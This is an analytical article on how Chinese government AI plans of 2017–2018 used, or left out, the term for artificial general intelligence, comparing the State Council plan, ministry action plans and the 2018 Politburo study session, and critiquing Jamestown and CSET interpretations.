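# Artificial General Intelligence in Chinese AI Policy: Why the Plans of 2017–2018 Barely Named It, and When That Changed

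## Which documents make Chinese AI policy, and what words do they use for general AI?

The Communist Party and government steer China's work on artificial intelligence (AI) through written plans, opinions, notices and local measures. Some of these documents cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The usual Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), most neutrally translated as "general AI". In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national AI plan running to 2030, which mentions general AI once, in a list of research topics. By March 2026 the term had appeared in the national Five-Year Plan and in statements of the Politburo, a party leadership body of about two dozen people. How much changed depends on the rank of each document and on what its drafters meant by the term.

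### Who issues what, and how much it binds

The Five-Year Plan ranks above every other government plan. The party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves it, according to *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The full text is called an "outline", but past outlines were the longest and most authoritative versions of the plan, according to the translators' note to *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

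On 12 March 2026 the legislature turned this practice into law, on the same day it approved the plan for 2026–2030. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, sets the enacted Chinese text beside its three drafts. Article 4 makes the Five-Year Plan the guide for all other plans at every level. Regions and ministries must keep their policies in line with its directions for industry (Article 26), and central government money goes first to the plan's major strategic tasks, policy measures and engineering projects (Article 27). Being listed among those tasks therefore gives a technology a claim on funds that a passing mention does not. The law came almost nine years after the 2017 AI plan, so it did not bind the people who wrote that plan, although Xinhua describes it as formalising a long-standing system.

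The State Council's own documents rank below the Five-Year Plan. *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, in force since July 2012 and reproduced in Chinese by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), lists fifteen types of official document. A *notice* passes on matters that lower bodies must carry out or know about. An *opinion* gives views on an important problem and ways of handling it. Neither is law in the strict sense. According to Climate Policy Radar, a database of climate laws and policies, China's Law on Legislation covers regulations and formal ministry rules but not notices, decisions or opinions. Officials still cannot treat these documents as optional. State Council notices go out to every level of government as policy directives, according to the Washington think tank CSIS, and the State Council issued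 its 2017 AI plan through a notice.

Opinions leave more room for discretion. Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a set on saving energy and cutting carbon that the central offices of the party and the State Council issued jointly in April 2026. Local officials could decide how to apply it, but the joint issue showed that all of China's most senior policymakers had approved the text. A day later the party and the State Council issued binding evaluation measures, under which a province fails if it misses any of five core indicators. The main example of opinions in AI policy is the State Council's August 2025 document on spreading AI through the economy and society (the "AI+ opinions").

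A ministry's action plan applies more narrowly. Under Article 16 of the paperwork rules, a ministry may not issue orders to a provincial government and may write only to the matching department there, within its own field. The AI action plan for 2018 to 2020, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released in December 2017, could therefore set out what provincial industry departments should promote, but it could not bind provincial governors.

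The public sees only a readout of Politburo meetings, the official published summary, and lower levels of government take guidance from its wording. The Politburo also holds collective study sessions, at which an outside academic or government expert leads a discussion on a chosen topic. CSIS treats the choice of topic as a possible sign of what senior leaders consider important. That is useful evidence, but an instruction in the readout of a regular meeting should count for more than the same words from an expert at a study session.

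Party newspapers then explain the new line. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, ranks the types of article in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. Editorials come first and "commentator" articles second, and both give views that the Central Committee has approved. Articles under an official's own name rank lower. In 2015, the head of the party's history research office wrote under his own name in the *Beijing Daily*, a city paper, about the timetable for Xi Jinping's "Chinese Dream". Wang reads the article as the view of an influential person, and possibly of the leadership, but not as a statement of the party's position. Explanatory articles are still useful because even many party members struggle to catch small changes of wording in a major report, according to the Center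 for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report*.

Provinces and cities issue their own plans and measures. The planning law now requires a province to send its draft five-year plan to the State Council's planning department, which checks it against the national plan, but the same article also requires localities to bring out their local character. A city's measures to support an industry would normally count as "administrative normative documents". The State Council General Office's 2018 notice on controlling such documents, *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知*, defines them as public texts that affect the rights and duties of citizens and organisations and have general binding force. They rank below regulations and formal rules. A municipal measure on general AI can therefore be fully official in its own city but still be weak evidence of what national leaders think.

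### Why one added phrase can matter

Party officials attach unusual weight to set political phrases, which they call *tifa* (提法), or "formulations". According to Wang, leaders argue over a formulation in internal channels and publish it once they have reached at least the appearance of agreement. Lower officials then repeat it word for word to show support. A change of wording in a top-level text is often the first public sign of a decision. Before 2013, party leaders gave markets a "fundamental role" in allocating resources. After that year's reforms the phrase became "decisive role", which meant that officials should interfere less. Patel's energy document is a recent example. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 had only promised to "promote the peaking" of coal and oil use, but the opinions a month later told officials to "strictly control" fossil fuels, and analysts treated the stronger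 verb as news.

The rules for official documents help such phrases spread. Article 19 requires drafters to follow party policy and to connect each new document with existing ones on the same subject. Once a term appears in a State Council or Politburo text, a provincial official can justify using it and has a reason to do so.

A term's absence from a document is much harder to interpret. Wang argues that Xi pushed from 2014 for a policy that gave security and economic development equal weight, but that the party as a whole openly endorsed the resulting phrase, an "integrated approach to development and security", only in 2020. Chinese newspapers used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. But Wang concedes that an analyst in 2014 could not have told from public sources that Xi's idea had failed to win support, which became clear only after the party endorsed it. The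 scarcity of general AI in an early plan is just as hard to explain, and perhaps harder, since there may have been no argument about the term at all.

A *tifa* expresses a political judgment, while "general AI" is primarily a technical noun. An instruction to develop general AI can work like a *tifa*, but the noun alone does not, so the verb used with it matters. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, offer a way to grade such wording. They gathered 337,056 central documents from 1949 to 2023, split them into paragraphs and devised a scale for how firmly each paragraph directs officials. At one end are targets that officials must reach and that count in their performance reviews. Language that merely "encourages, supports, and steers" gives permission, and some passages leave the matter to "relevant departments" to decide. Three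 trained coders started with an agreement score of 0.67 on these labels and reached 0.86 after weeks of practice, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the scale grades each paragraph separately, it can record both firm orders and loose permissions in a single plan.

Wang judges a phrase's importance by where it stands in the major documents, how it got there and whether other leaders take it up. Counting words is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Many analysts emphasized that "security" occurs 91 times in the 2022 party congress report, up from 54 in the 2017 report, but Wang rejects the inference they drew from the count.

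By these standards, an entry in a list of research topics is weak evidence of priority. Scientists can learn from it what kind of project the state might welcome, but it usually has no deadline, quantity or responsible agency. Drafters may also have included it to satisfy a colleague. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who had just translated the 2017 plan, compares the plan to a list for Santa Claus and judges that some of its terms served "to soothe ruffled feathers within a complex bureaucracy". It does not identify those terms, so the remark does not establish why general AI was included. The paper also warns against dismissing the plan as mere words, because officials had invested real political capital in it and considerable money would follow.

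### The 2017 plan

The plan's full title is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It appeared when public interest in AI was intense. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) records that the State Council completed the text on 8 July and released it on 20 July. In the opening pages, the drafters presented AI as a new focus of international competition, an engine of growth and a help with problems such as an ageing population. They also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

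They set goals in three steps:

| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

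Each step also has goals for ethical norms and regulation, from first rules in some areas by 2020 to a more complete legal system by 2030. The numerical targets are for industry size, and most of the other goals concern China's standing relative to other countries. No step has human-level AI as a goal, and the steps describe what machines should be able to do only in general terms. By 2025, for example, AI "with autonomous learning ability" should achieve breakthroughs in many areas.

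Creemers and colleagues saw the Ministry of Science and Technology as the force behind the plan. In their account, the ministry had been losing influence, and AI gave it a way to stay relevant. The plan provided for a new AI Plan Promotion Office inside the ministry. A leading role for a science ministry would fit the amount of space the plan gives to research directions, from "swarm intelligence" (many agents solving a problem together) to hybrids of human and machine intelligence.

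### The vocabulary

The English and Chinese terms for AGI come from two colleagues. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence", for the same concept. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, China specialists at CSET, gave this history in an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*. Goertzel later said he preferred the word order of Pei Wang's term but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misunderstand "GAI". The Chinese term therefore originally meant AGI, but a ministry official using it fifteen or twenty years later may have meant something else.

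Chinese policy writing also uses several terms related to general AI. Specialised AI (专用人工智能), usually treated as the opposite of general AI, does one kind of task, such as recognising faces. Strong AI (强人工智能) reasons in a human-like way across tasks, and only some authors equate it with general AI. Brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能) is AI modelled on how the brain processes information, a method that a laboratory can pursue with or without aiming for AGI. The 2017 plan lists it among its goals for 2030.

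The adjective 通用 can mean "general" or "for general use", so 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which handles many tasks but need not match human ability. Hannas and Chang hold that Chinese authors use the term interchangeably with "AGI", but other analysts dispute this.

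## Did the policies of 2017 and 2018 leave artificial general intelligence out?

Chinese AI policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" general AI by name, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published in its journal *China Brief* in October 2025. But the term, 通用人工智能, does appear, though only once across five of the main central texts of those years. It comes at the end of a list of research topics in the State Council's plan of July 2017. It is absent from the documents that three ministries then wrote to carry out the plan, and from Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo about AI in October 2018. How much the single mention matters depends on its place in the plan.

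### One line in a box of research topics

The 2017 plan has four boxes, which give details that the surrounding prose leaves out. Box 1 covers basic theory and has eight numbered items, starting with "big-data intelligence theory". Under that heading the State Council's drafters listed five things to research:

- AI methods that combine data with existing knowledge
- cognitive computing centred on understanding language and images
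- deep reasoning and "creative AI"
- intelligent decision-making with incomplete information
- 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI"

The list ends with 等 ("and so on"). The State Council's official gazette prints the same wording, so the phrase is not just an error in one online copy.

The plan does not discuss general AI anywhere else. The passage just before the box, which sets goals for research on big-data intelligence, does not mention it. That passage lists unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) and deep reasoning as the hard problems, and calls for a language-centred model of cognitive computing.

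The term is also missing from the goals, which do name particular kinds of AI. The goals for 2020 were progress in big-data, cross-media (combining text, images, sound and other kinds of data), swarm, hybrid and autonomous intelligence. Those for 2030 were major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. General AI would have fitted easily into either list. The term is also absent from the industrial tasks, which cover six new industries, from robots to sensors for connected devices, and six existing sectors, such as farming and finance. The outline of the major national research project that the plan set up names five fields of theory and five of technology, but it doesn't include the term either.

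The drafters' grouping of the theories is better evidence of what they meant by general AI. They divided basic research into two main groups. The first had "clear application goals" and might upgrade existing AI technology. It covered big-data intelligence, along with cross-media, hybrid, swarm and autonomous systems. The second, "frontier basic theory", might change the whole paradigm of AI, and covered advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. General AI is listed under big-data intelligence, in the first group. Someone who thought of it as a machine with human abilities across the board would more naturally have put it in the second. The placement does not settle what the drafters meant, but it suggests something closer to a mathematical extension of data-driven methods.

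Even the plan's one mention of general AI depends on how the phrase is read. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a reader must decide whether 通用 ("general") goes with "artificial intelligence" or with the "mathematical models" that follow. On the second reading, the topic would be general-purpose mathematical models for AI, and the plan would not mention general AI at all. 通用 appears in this looser sense five more times in the plan, describing computing paradigms for swarm intelligence, a hybrid computing architecture, software, technical standards shared by the military and civilians, and high-end chips.

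Two considerations favour the first reading. 通用人工智能 was already a technical term, which a specialist would read as a single phrase. Also, two entries earlier in the same list, the drafters wrote of theories and methods of "creative AI", where the adjective plainly describes the AI. The correct count is therefore probably one, but a search engine alone cannot establish that.

The plan never uses the related term "strong AI" (强人工智能) for a kind of machine. A text search finds those characters repeatedly, but always within 加强人工智能 or 增强人工智能, which mean "strengthen AI", so raw hits for the term are misleading.

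### What readers of English saw

DigiChina published its translation on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the plan came out, and it became the standard English version. It translates the last topic under big-data intelligence as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". This changes "mathematical" to "data", which looks like a slip, and "general" to "common", which fits the reading in which 通用 describes the models. English readers would not suspect that the Chinese contains the usual term for AGI.

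The translators habitually rendered 通用 as "common". They also wrote of "common" swarm-intelligence paradigms, a "common use" hybrid architecture and "common software", and in most of these places the word was reasonable. They invited corrections and showed no sign of wanting to hide anything. When DigiChina republished the translation in October 2018, it changed only the plan's English title, from "Next Generation" to "New Generation".

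A reader who searched the English translation for "general" would miss the one place where the Chinese has "general AI" and find the word in places unrelated to artificial general intelligence. For example, the heading of Box 2 is "Key General Technologies", but the Chinese adjective there is 共性, meaning "shared" or "generic", which policy drafters use for technologies that many industries need.

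This could help explain why people came to believe that the plan avoided the term, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Jamestown article quotes the Chinese text.

### What the ministries did with the phrase

Once the State Council had used the term, any ministry carrying out the 2017 plan could safely repeat it. The plan also called for officials to divide up its tasks, name the units responsible and set schedules. If the line in Box 1 reflected a real priority, it should have received a budget or a deadline in the ministries' own documents.

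The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology acted first, with its action plan for 2018 to 2020. The text does not contain 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), or even the adjective 通用 (general) on its own. In the release notice of 12 December 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry emphasizes turning new AI technology into industrial products and combining it with manufacturing. The plan names eight kinds of product, including connected cars, service robots and translation systems, and sets numerical targets for most of them.

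By 2020, face recognition in complex moving scenes was to detect more than 97% of faces and identify more than 90% correctly. Chinese speech recognition was to average 96% accuracy across different settings, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85% accuracy. Even the stabilised camera mount on a consumer drone had a precision target of 0.005 degrees. A comparable target for general AI is hard to imagine.

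The ministry also had a different job from the State Council's drafters. According to China Daily (2017), Lu Chuncong, who directed a policy institute at the ministry's think tank, said the new plan put more weight on the layout of the industry, while the July plan concentrated on technological breakthroughs. The term's absence from a three-year industrial plan is therefore unsurprising, whatever officials thought about AGI.

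Universities are a better test because they do basic research. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, issued on 2 April 2018, asked them to pursue eight fields of basic theory. These fields match the eight headings of Box 1 in the 2017 plan, in the same order, but the ministry left out the topics under those headings, including general AI. This looks more like the ordinary result of shortening a long list than a decision about general AI in particular.

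The wording closest to AGI in the Ministry of Education's Chinese text is a call for new models and methods with "strong generalisation and transfer" (泛化迁移能力强). In machine learning, a system generalises when it performs well on new data, and it transfers when it applies what it learned from one task to another. AGI would need both abilities, but they would also improve specialised systems. Most of the ministry's firm targets concern teaching. By 2020 it wanted 100 degree programmes combining AI with another subject, 50 textbooks of international standard, 50 national-level online courses and 50 AI schools or research institutes.

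In English, this document can mislead readers in the opposite way from the 2017 plan. CSET's translation uses the phrase "key general-purpose technologies", which could be mistaken for a reference to general-purpose AI. The Chinese word is again 共性, which describes technologies that many users share.

The most informative follow-up document is the one that distributed research money, the *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. It invited applications for 2018 to start the major project that the 2017 plan had announced. It set out 16 research tasks, including seven in basic theory with up to three projects each, and planned 870 million yuan of central government funding. Officials could have used it to act on the line in Box 1.

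Box 1 lists general AI, but the ministry's 2018 guide never uses the term 通用人工智能, and none of its tasks covers mathematical models of general AI. Decision-making with incomplete information, the entry just before general AI in Box 1, became a task of its own, on games in which the players cannot see everything. Swarm intelligence and hybrid systems with a "human in the loop" also received tasks in basic theory. The ministry was clearly drawing on Box 1 and passed over general AI. One year's guide could not fund everything, so the omission shows that general AI was a low priority in 2018, but need not mean that the ministry rejected it.

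An earlier version came closer to the term. The ministry's consultation draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, has 通用 in two research aims from which it later disappeared:

| Task | Aim in the draft | Aim in the final guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, perception in open environments | "General-type perceptual intelligence" (通用型感知智能) | Breakthroughs in adaptive perceptual intelligence |
| 1.4, games with incomplete information | "Task-oriented" basic models of "general intelligence" (通用智能) | Basic models of intelligence |

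There is little evidence that officials set out to remove the idea of general intelligence. Neither version gives a reason for the changes, and the drafters revised much else at the same time. They widened a task on collaborative software development to group behaviour in general, and they cut a task on open-source platforms. They also kept 通用 in one place, as part of the goal of finding a way to move from "directed reasoning to general reasoning" (通用推理). In that same task they added the word "human-like" to the description of the reasoning system they wanted, so they were not removing every comparison with people.

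Even the draft's "task-oriented" model of general intelligence for playing games was a long way from AGI. A reviewer may have found "general" too vague for a project that applicants would have to complete in three to five years, but this is a guess.

### The Politburo's study session of October 2018

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its ninth collective study session, on the state of AI and its trends. Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave the lecture. He also sat on the advisory committee that the government had formed that year to help carry out the 2017 plan. Xi then spoke, and Xinhua published a long account of his remarks.

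DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of that account does not mention general AI. An earlier DigiChina translation had rendered 通用 ("general") as "common", so this omission alone would be weak evidence. But "common" appears only once in the English account, in the phrase "critical common technology systems", which matches a heading in the 2017 plan that uses 共性, the word for shared technologies. The Jamestown Foundation, which quotes the Chinese account at some length, also accepts that Xi did not use the term for AGI.

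Xi did speak ambitiously about research, saying he wanted scientists to charge into the "no man's land" of AI and make "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" in theories, methods, tools and systems. The second phrase comes almost word for word from the opening principles of the 2017 plan, where it applies to AI research as a whole. His list of AI's new characteristics, such as deep learning and cooperation between people and machines, also follows the plan's introduction. Xi was repeating the plan's most general and prominent language, which had never included general AI. Much of the rest of the speech concerned uses of AI in industry, public services and government.

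According to the readout, Gao explained the subject to the Politburo and offered opinions and suggestions, but it does not include their content. He may have discussed general AI at length or not at all. If the term did come up, the readout shows only that the leadership chose not to pass it down to lower officials.

Across the five texts, the results are as follows:

| Document | Issuer | Date | Uses of 通用人工智能 | Where and in what role, or nearest wording |
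|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | July 2017 | 1 | Box 1, item 1: last of five research topics under big-data intelligence |
| Three-year action plan for the AI industry | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | December 2017 | 0 | None; 通用 does not occur |
| AI action plan for universities | Ministry of Education | April 2018 | 0 | "Strong generalisation and transfer" |
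| Project guide for the national AI research programme | Ministry of Science and Technology | 2018 | 0 | "General reasoning", within one task |
| Account of the Politburo study session | Xinhua | October 2018 | 0 (English translation) | "No man's land" of AI research |

These are central policy texts. They do not include local plans or the 2018 lectures and white papers in which experts could speak more freely.

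### How the Jamestown article contradicts itself

The Jamestown article argues that AGI has moved since 2017 from an unstated objective to an open policy goal. It quotes the line from Box 1 in Chinese as evidence that the ambition was there from the start, translating it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The quoted line contains the term 通用人工智能, but the article's next section claims, as evidence of a later change, that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use that term.

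The words "by name" make it difficult to read "invoking" as adopting the term as a policy aim, although that reading would make the claim correct and would suit the section's heading, which has AGI moving "From Horizon to Policy Goal". The ambiguous Chinese grammar doesn't justify the claim either, because the article's own translation treats "general artificial intelligence" as a single term.

The article also overstates the significance of the phrase it quotes when it says that the State Council's plan "defines" new-generation AI to include models of general AI. The plan contains no such definition. Its introduction describes the new generation of AI by listing features such as deep learning, human-machine cooperation and autonomous control. The line on general AI is in a list of research topics, and a government can fund research on a subject without including it in its definition of AI.

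Jamestown also claims that "frontier" has always covered AGI models in the party's vocabulary. This has some basis, since the whole subsection on basic theory opens with a reference to "major frontier" questions in science. But where the drafters separated frontier theory from theory with clear applications, they put the heading that general AI appears under in the second group. The article's other quotation, on AI with "strong generalization capabilities", does come from the frontier passage, where it describes an aim of advanced machine learning. A system can generalise well and still do only one job, such as recognising tumours in scans from a hospital that was not in its training data.

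The article's account of 2018 has a similar weakness. It says that Xi's instructions put the plan's "AGI objectives" into operation, while conceding that he did not use the term. The plan had no objectives under that name. Xi's call for disruptive breakthroughs is compatible with wanting AGI, but equally with wanting better chips and original algorithms, which the 2017 plan had acknowledged China lacked.

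The central government named general AI only once in these documents, as a topic for research into big data. It set no goal, date or industrial task for general AI, and in 2018 its main AI research programme offered no money for work under that name. Officials may still have wanted human-level machines but described them in other words, such as brain-inspired intelligence.

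## Did the early plans pursue AGI under other names?

Several passages in the 2017 plan describe machines that match or outdo people, but none uses the term "general AI". The most striking one calls for "hybrid" intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed" (接近或超过) the human level. Read on its own, that comes close to a definition of AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have used public documents and scientific papers to make the fullest case that the Chinese state was seeking AGI. Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China. Other readers think the plan had no such goal.

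### What the passages are about

The clause on human-level learning and thinking comes from a passage on "hybrid enhanced intelligence" (混合增强智能). The State Council's plan calls for theories of how people and machines could understand a situation and make decisions together, along with work on intuition, causation and memory. The matching entry in Box 1, the plan's list of basic theory, starts with hybrid intelligence that has a "human in the loop" (人在回路), meaning that a person takes part while the system runs. Another box lists platforms for the field, including a human-in-the-loop "driving brain", a test platform for cars that a person and a computer drive together, and a system to support the safe running of nuclear power stations. In such systems the person and the machine would reach the human level jointly, whereas an AGI would reach it without a person.

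The wording is still slightly odd, because a team with a person in it already has human intelligence and doesn't need to "approach" the human level. The drafters may have been thinking of the machine's share of the work, since the same entry in Box 1 asks for research on machine intuition and associative memory, or they may just have written loosely. They attached no test or list of tasks to the phrase, so nobody could later have checked whether a laboratory had achieved it.

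Elsewhere the drafters compared machines with people on a single ability, perception. They wanted cross-media perception to reach "superhuman perception" (超人感知), and in Box 1 they called for sensing beyond human sight. A camera that reads number plates in the dark would meet that description. The characters for "superintelligence" (超级智能) also appear in Box 3, within the phrase 大规模超级智能计算支撑环境, but the phrase almost certainly refers to AI computing on a very large scale, because the item next to it is an AI supercomputing centre.

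The Jamestown Foundation's case that AGI was an "implicit objective" from 2017 relies on the plan's call for AI that generalises well. The drafters asked in the same sentence for high interpretability, meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its results. The Box 1 entry on advanced machine learning lists learning from few examples, deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with neural networks) and learning that protects privacy, among other methods. These were standard research topics by 2017. Some would be useful for building AGI, but the drafters did not make that connection.

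The 2017 plan sets a 2025 deadline for a breakthrough in autonomous learning. The same sentence mentions "leading research results in many fields", which describes the breadth of Chinese research rather than the range of tasks any one machine could do. The plan's introduction also lists autonomous learning among the areas where China already had some capacity to leap ahead, so the drafters seem to have thought it was within reach. It would have been strange to write that about human-level AI in 2017.

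The plan sets a 2030 deadline for brain-inspired intelligence. It calls for theories of how brains encode and remember information, learn and reason, and of how computers could do the same on a large scale. Its most ambitious sentence on the subject comes later, in a paragraph on chips, and calls for brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning and "growth in intelligence" (智能增长). A machine with common sense that becomes more intelligent over time is close to what many AGI researchers want, so this sentence is probably the plan's best evidence for the view that AGI was the aim. But it has no deadline of its own, and the matching entry in Box 2 covers only processors, sensors, computing architectures and an operating system.

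The society the drafters imagined also fits AGI badly. They expected AI to take over more and more "simple, repetitive and dangerous" tasks, which would leave people with better jobs and more room for creativity. People and machines working together would become the normal way to produce goods and services. Officials who expected AGI would have had to ask what happens when machines can do the creative jobs too. The drafters told regulators to concentrate on risks to employment in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. They did also ask for international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which might mean robots slipping out of human control, but they never explained the phrase.

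### How the CSET argument developed

In *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang (2021) argued that the most interesting part of the plan was a state programme to "merge" human and artificial intelligence. They did not begin by claiming that the plan had an AGI goal. As earlier evidence, they cited China's 2006 science plan, which already had brain science and cognition among its top research priorities, and the 15-year China Brain Project, approved in March 2016. The first ministerial notice they found that mentioned AI dates from July 2015 and treated it as an aid to commercial products. On their account, the state's interest in the brain came before its AI policy and shaped it.

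They also counted 27 uses of "brain" in the 2017 plan and about 20 of "brain-inspired" (类脑), and both figures are correct for the Chinese text. However, twelve of the twenty uses of 类脑 are in a single paragraph on frontier theory and the matching entry in Box 1, and another five are in the passages on chips. The counts show that brain-inspired computing was one well-developed research direction, not that the whole plan was built around the brain.

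Their translation "merge" is less certain. The Chinese word is 混合, which the drafters used to mean "hybrid". They applied it to systems that combine people and machines, to computing architectures, and to models that mix quantum algorithms with ordinary high-performance computing. When they wrote about bringing AI and neuroscience together, they used a different phrase, 交叉融合 (roughly "cross-disciplinary integration"), and listed neuroscience among seven subjects that included economics and sociology.

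Research grants are better evidence of what the state wanted. In August 2017 the National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of state grants to individual scholars, invited proposals for 25 AI projects. Hannas and Chang describe most of these as brain-related, although only two of the ten research areas have "brain" in their titles. In January 2018 the foundation's guidelines made AI a separate category for the first time. They had nine subcategories for AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience, such as modelling attention and memory, brain-like chips, and brain-computer interfaces. The state was therefore inviting brain-inspired research soon after the plan, but none of the nine subcategories mentions general AI.

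In the plan's opening paragraph, the drafters aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI. To Hannas and Chang, this also suggested a scenario familiar from writing on AI safety, in which a country with an early lead uses its AI to build better AI until nobody can catch up. But the drafters wrote nothing about AI improving itself. They used the phrase only once more, in a principle about original innovation and "high-end" development, and governments want to be first in many industries where no such runaway effect is possible.

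In 2021, Hannas and Chang wrote cautiously about AGI under the heading "The Chimera of AGI," saying that the brain research might be aimed at AGI or might reach it by accident. In a survey of Chinese AI scientists, 74% expected brain-inspired work to lead to general AI, as did 83% of specialists in brain-inspired AI. Hannas and Chang thought China was unlikely to reach AGI by this route within five years. They also doubted that AGI was the best way to picture the outcome and were more worried about a blend of human and computer.

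At least one scientist tied the leadership's language to general AI. In June 2019, Xu Bo, the director of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the science ministry's newspaper that Xi Jinping had called for research into AI's "unmanned areas". Xu then described autonomous evolution as a bridge from weak AI to general AI. He chaired a strategic advisory committee on new-generation AI, so his views had some official standing. But he made the connection to general AI himself, almost eight months after Xi's speech, and a scientist who wants support has good reason to present his own goal as the leader's.

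In the next study, *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues looked beyond brain research and used public sources to identify who in China was taking steps towards general AI. They described work at some 30 organisations, chosen for their standing, achievements, publications and declared intentions. They sorted the work into mainstream computational approaches such as deep learning, brain-inspired AI (including attempts to reproduce whole brains), and brain-computer interfaces. They also built a database and a prototype "watchboard" for analysts to follow Chinese AI and perhaps forecast events.

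They listed five possible ways to build advanced AI:

- write algorithms that imitate human behaviour
- reverse-engineer the brain
- run something like evolution at high speed on computers
- design a kind of intelligence that need not resemble ours
- connect people's brains to machines

With routes this varied, much ambitious AI research can count as a step towards general AI, whatever the researchers intend. The study also describes its three research areas as named in the 2017 plan, which is only loosely true. The plan does not contain the Chinese term for brain-computer interfaces (脑机接口), and the nearest wording is a single mention of "brain-machine coordination".

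They also found that in 2017 a national engineering laboratory for deep learning, led by the search company Baidu, announced that it meant to "build a research platform for general AI". A laboratory with national status was therefore using the term openly in the same year that the State Council put it in one line of a box. This is evidence that the term was not taboo, but it is weaker evidence about the plan's aims, since the ambition was the laboratory's own.

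By 2023 the claim about the plan was much stronger. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), which Hannas and Chang wrote with Maximilian Riesenhuber and Daniel Chou, opens by claiming that China announced its intent to create AGI in the 2017 plan. The introduction adds that the plan names general AI as a key to dominating world AI, and brain-inspired AI as a path towards it. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* describes the move towards broadly capable AI as "a matter of state policy".

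These descriptions of the plan are wrong. The plan lists general AI under big-data intelligence, puts brain-inspired computing under a separate heading, and does not connect the two. Neither of the sentences about first-mover advantage mentions general AI.

The meaning of the goal also shifted from one work to the next:

| Work | What the researchers meant by AGI or general AI | What they took from the 2017 plan |
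|---|---|---|
| Hannas and Chang, 2021 | Human-level AI, a possible result of brain research | An aim to "merge" human and artificial intelligence |
| Hannas and colleagues, 2022 | Broadly capable AI that works by itself in new situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence | An aim to lead the world in AI, including cutting-edge research |
| CSET, 2023 | "Broadly capable" AI, "also called" AGI | An announcement of intent to build it |

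In 2022 the researchers explicitly rejected the term AGI and its association with human-level machines. A year later they used the term again for much the same broad idea. By 2025, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues) defined general AI as the point at which computers reach or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. Someone who reads these works together could easily mistake evidence of broadly capable AI for evidence of human-level AI.

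### What 850 papers can show

The 2023 study tested whether Chinese claims to be working on general AI were genuine. It started with a dozen topics that it treated as obstacles to AGI or as human abilities that better algorithms might supply, including memory, perception, common-sense reasoning, artificial emotion, robots that learn from their surroundings, and chips that imitate nerve cells. It then searched large collections of Chinese and English papers from 2018 to 2022 and found about 500 relevant papers.

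They then scored each paper, giving it two points if an expert judged it significant and one each for a well-ranked journal, national-level funding, frequent citation and many downloads. If a paper scored three or more, the researchers looked up its authors' other work. After further searches and several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers.

These covered every topic on the list, and 105 of them belonged under more than one. A separate group of 61 papers discussed AGI without addressing a particular problem. More than 2,000 people wrote the 850 papers. Peking University had 153 papers, the Institute of Automation 152 and Tsinghua University 139. Five Beijing institutions accounted for about 70% of the set.

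This is good evidence that many capable Chinese scientists were working on problems that an AGI would have to solve, but much weaker evidence of what the state intended. Scientists in many countries work on memory, perception and reinforcement learning, and the study doesn't compare China with any other country. The same search of American papers might have found as many or more, and few people would take that as proof of a federal AGI programme.

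The papers also cannot show how much of China's effort went into general AI. Because the researchers were looking for advanced work, they removed thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and "safe cities". They write that the set is not meant to represent Chinese AI research as a whole, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgments behind it.

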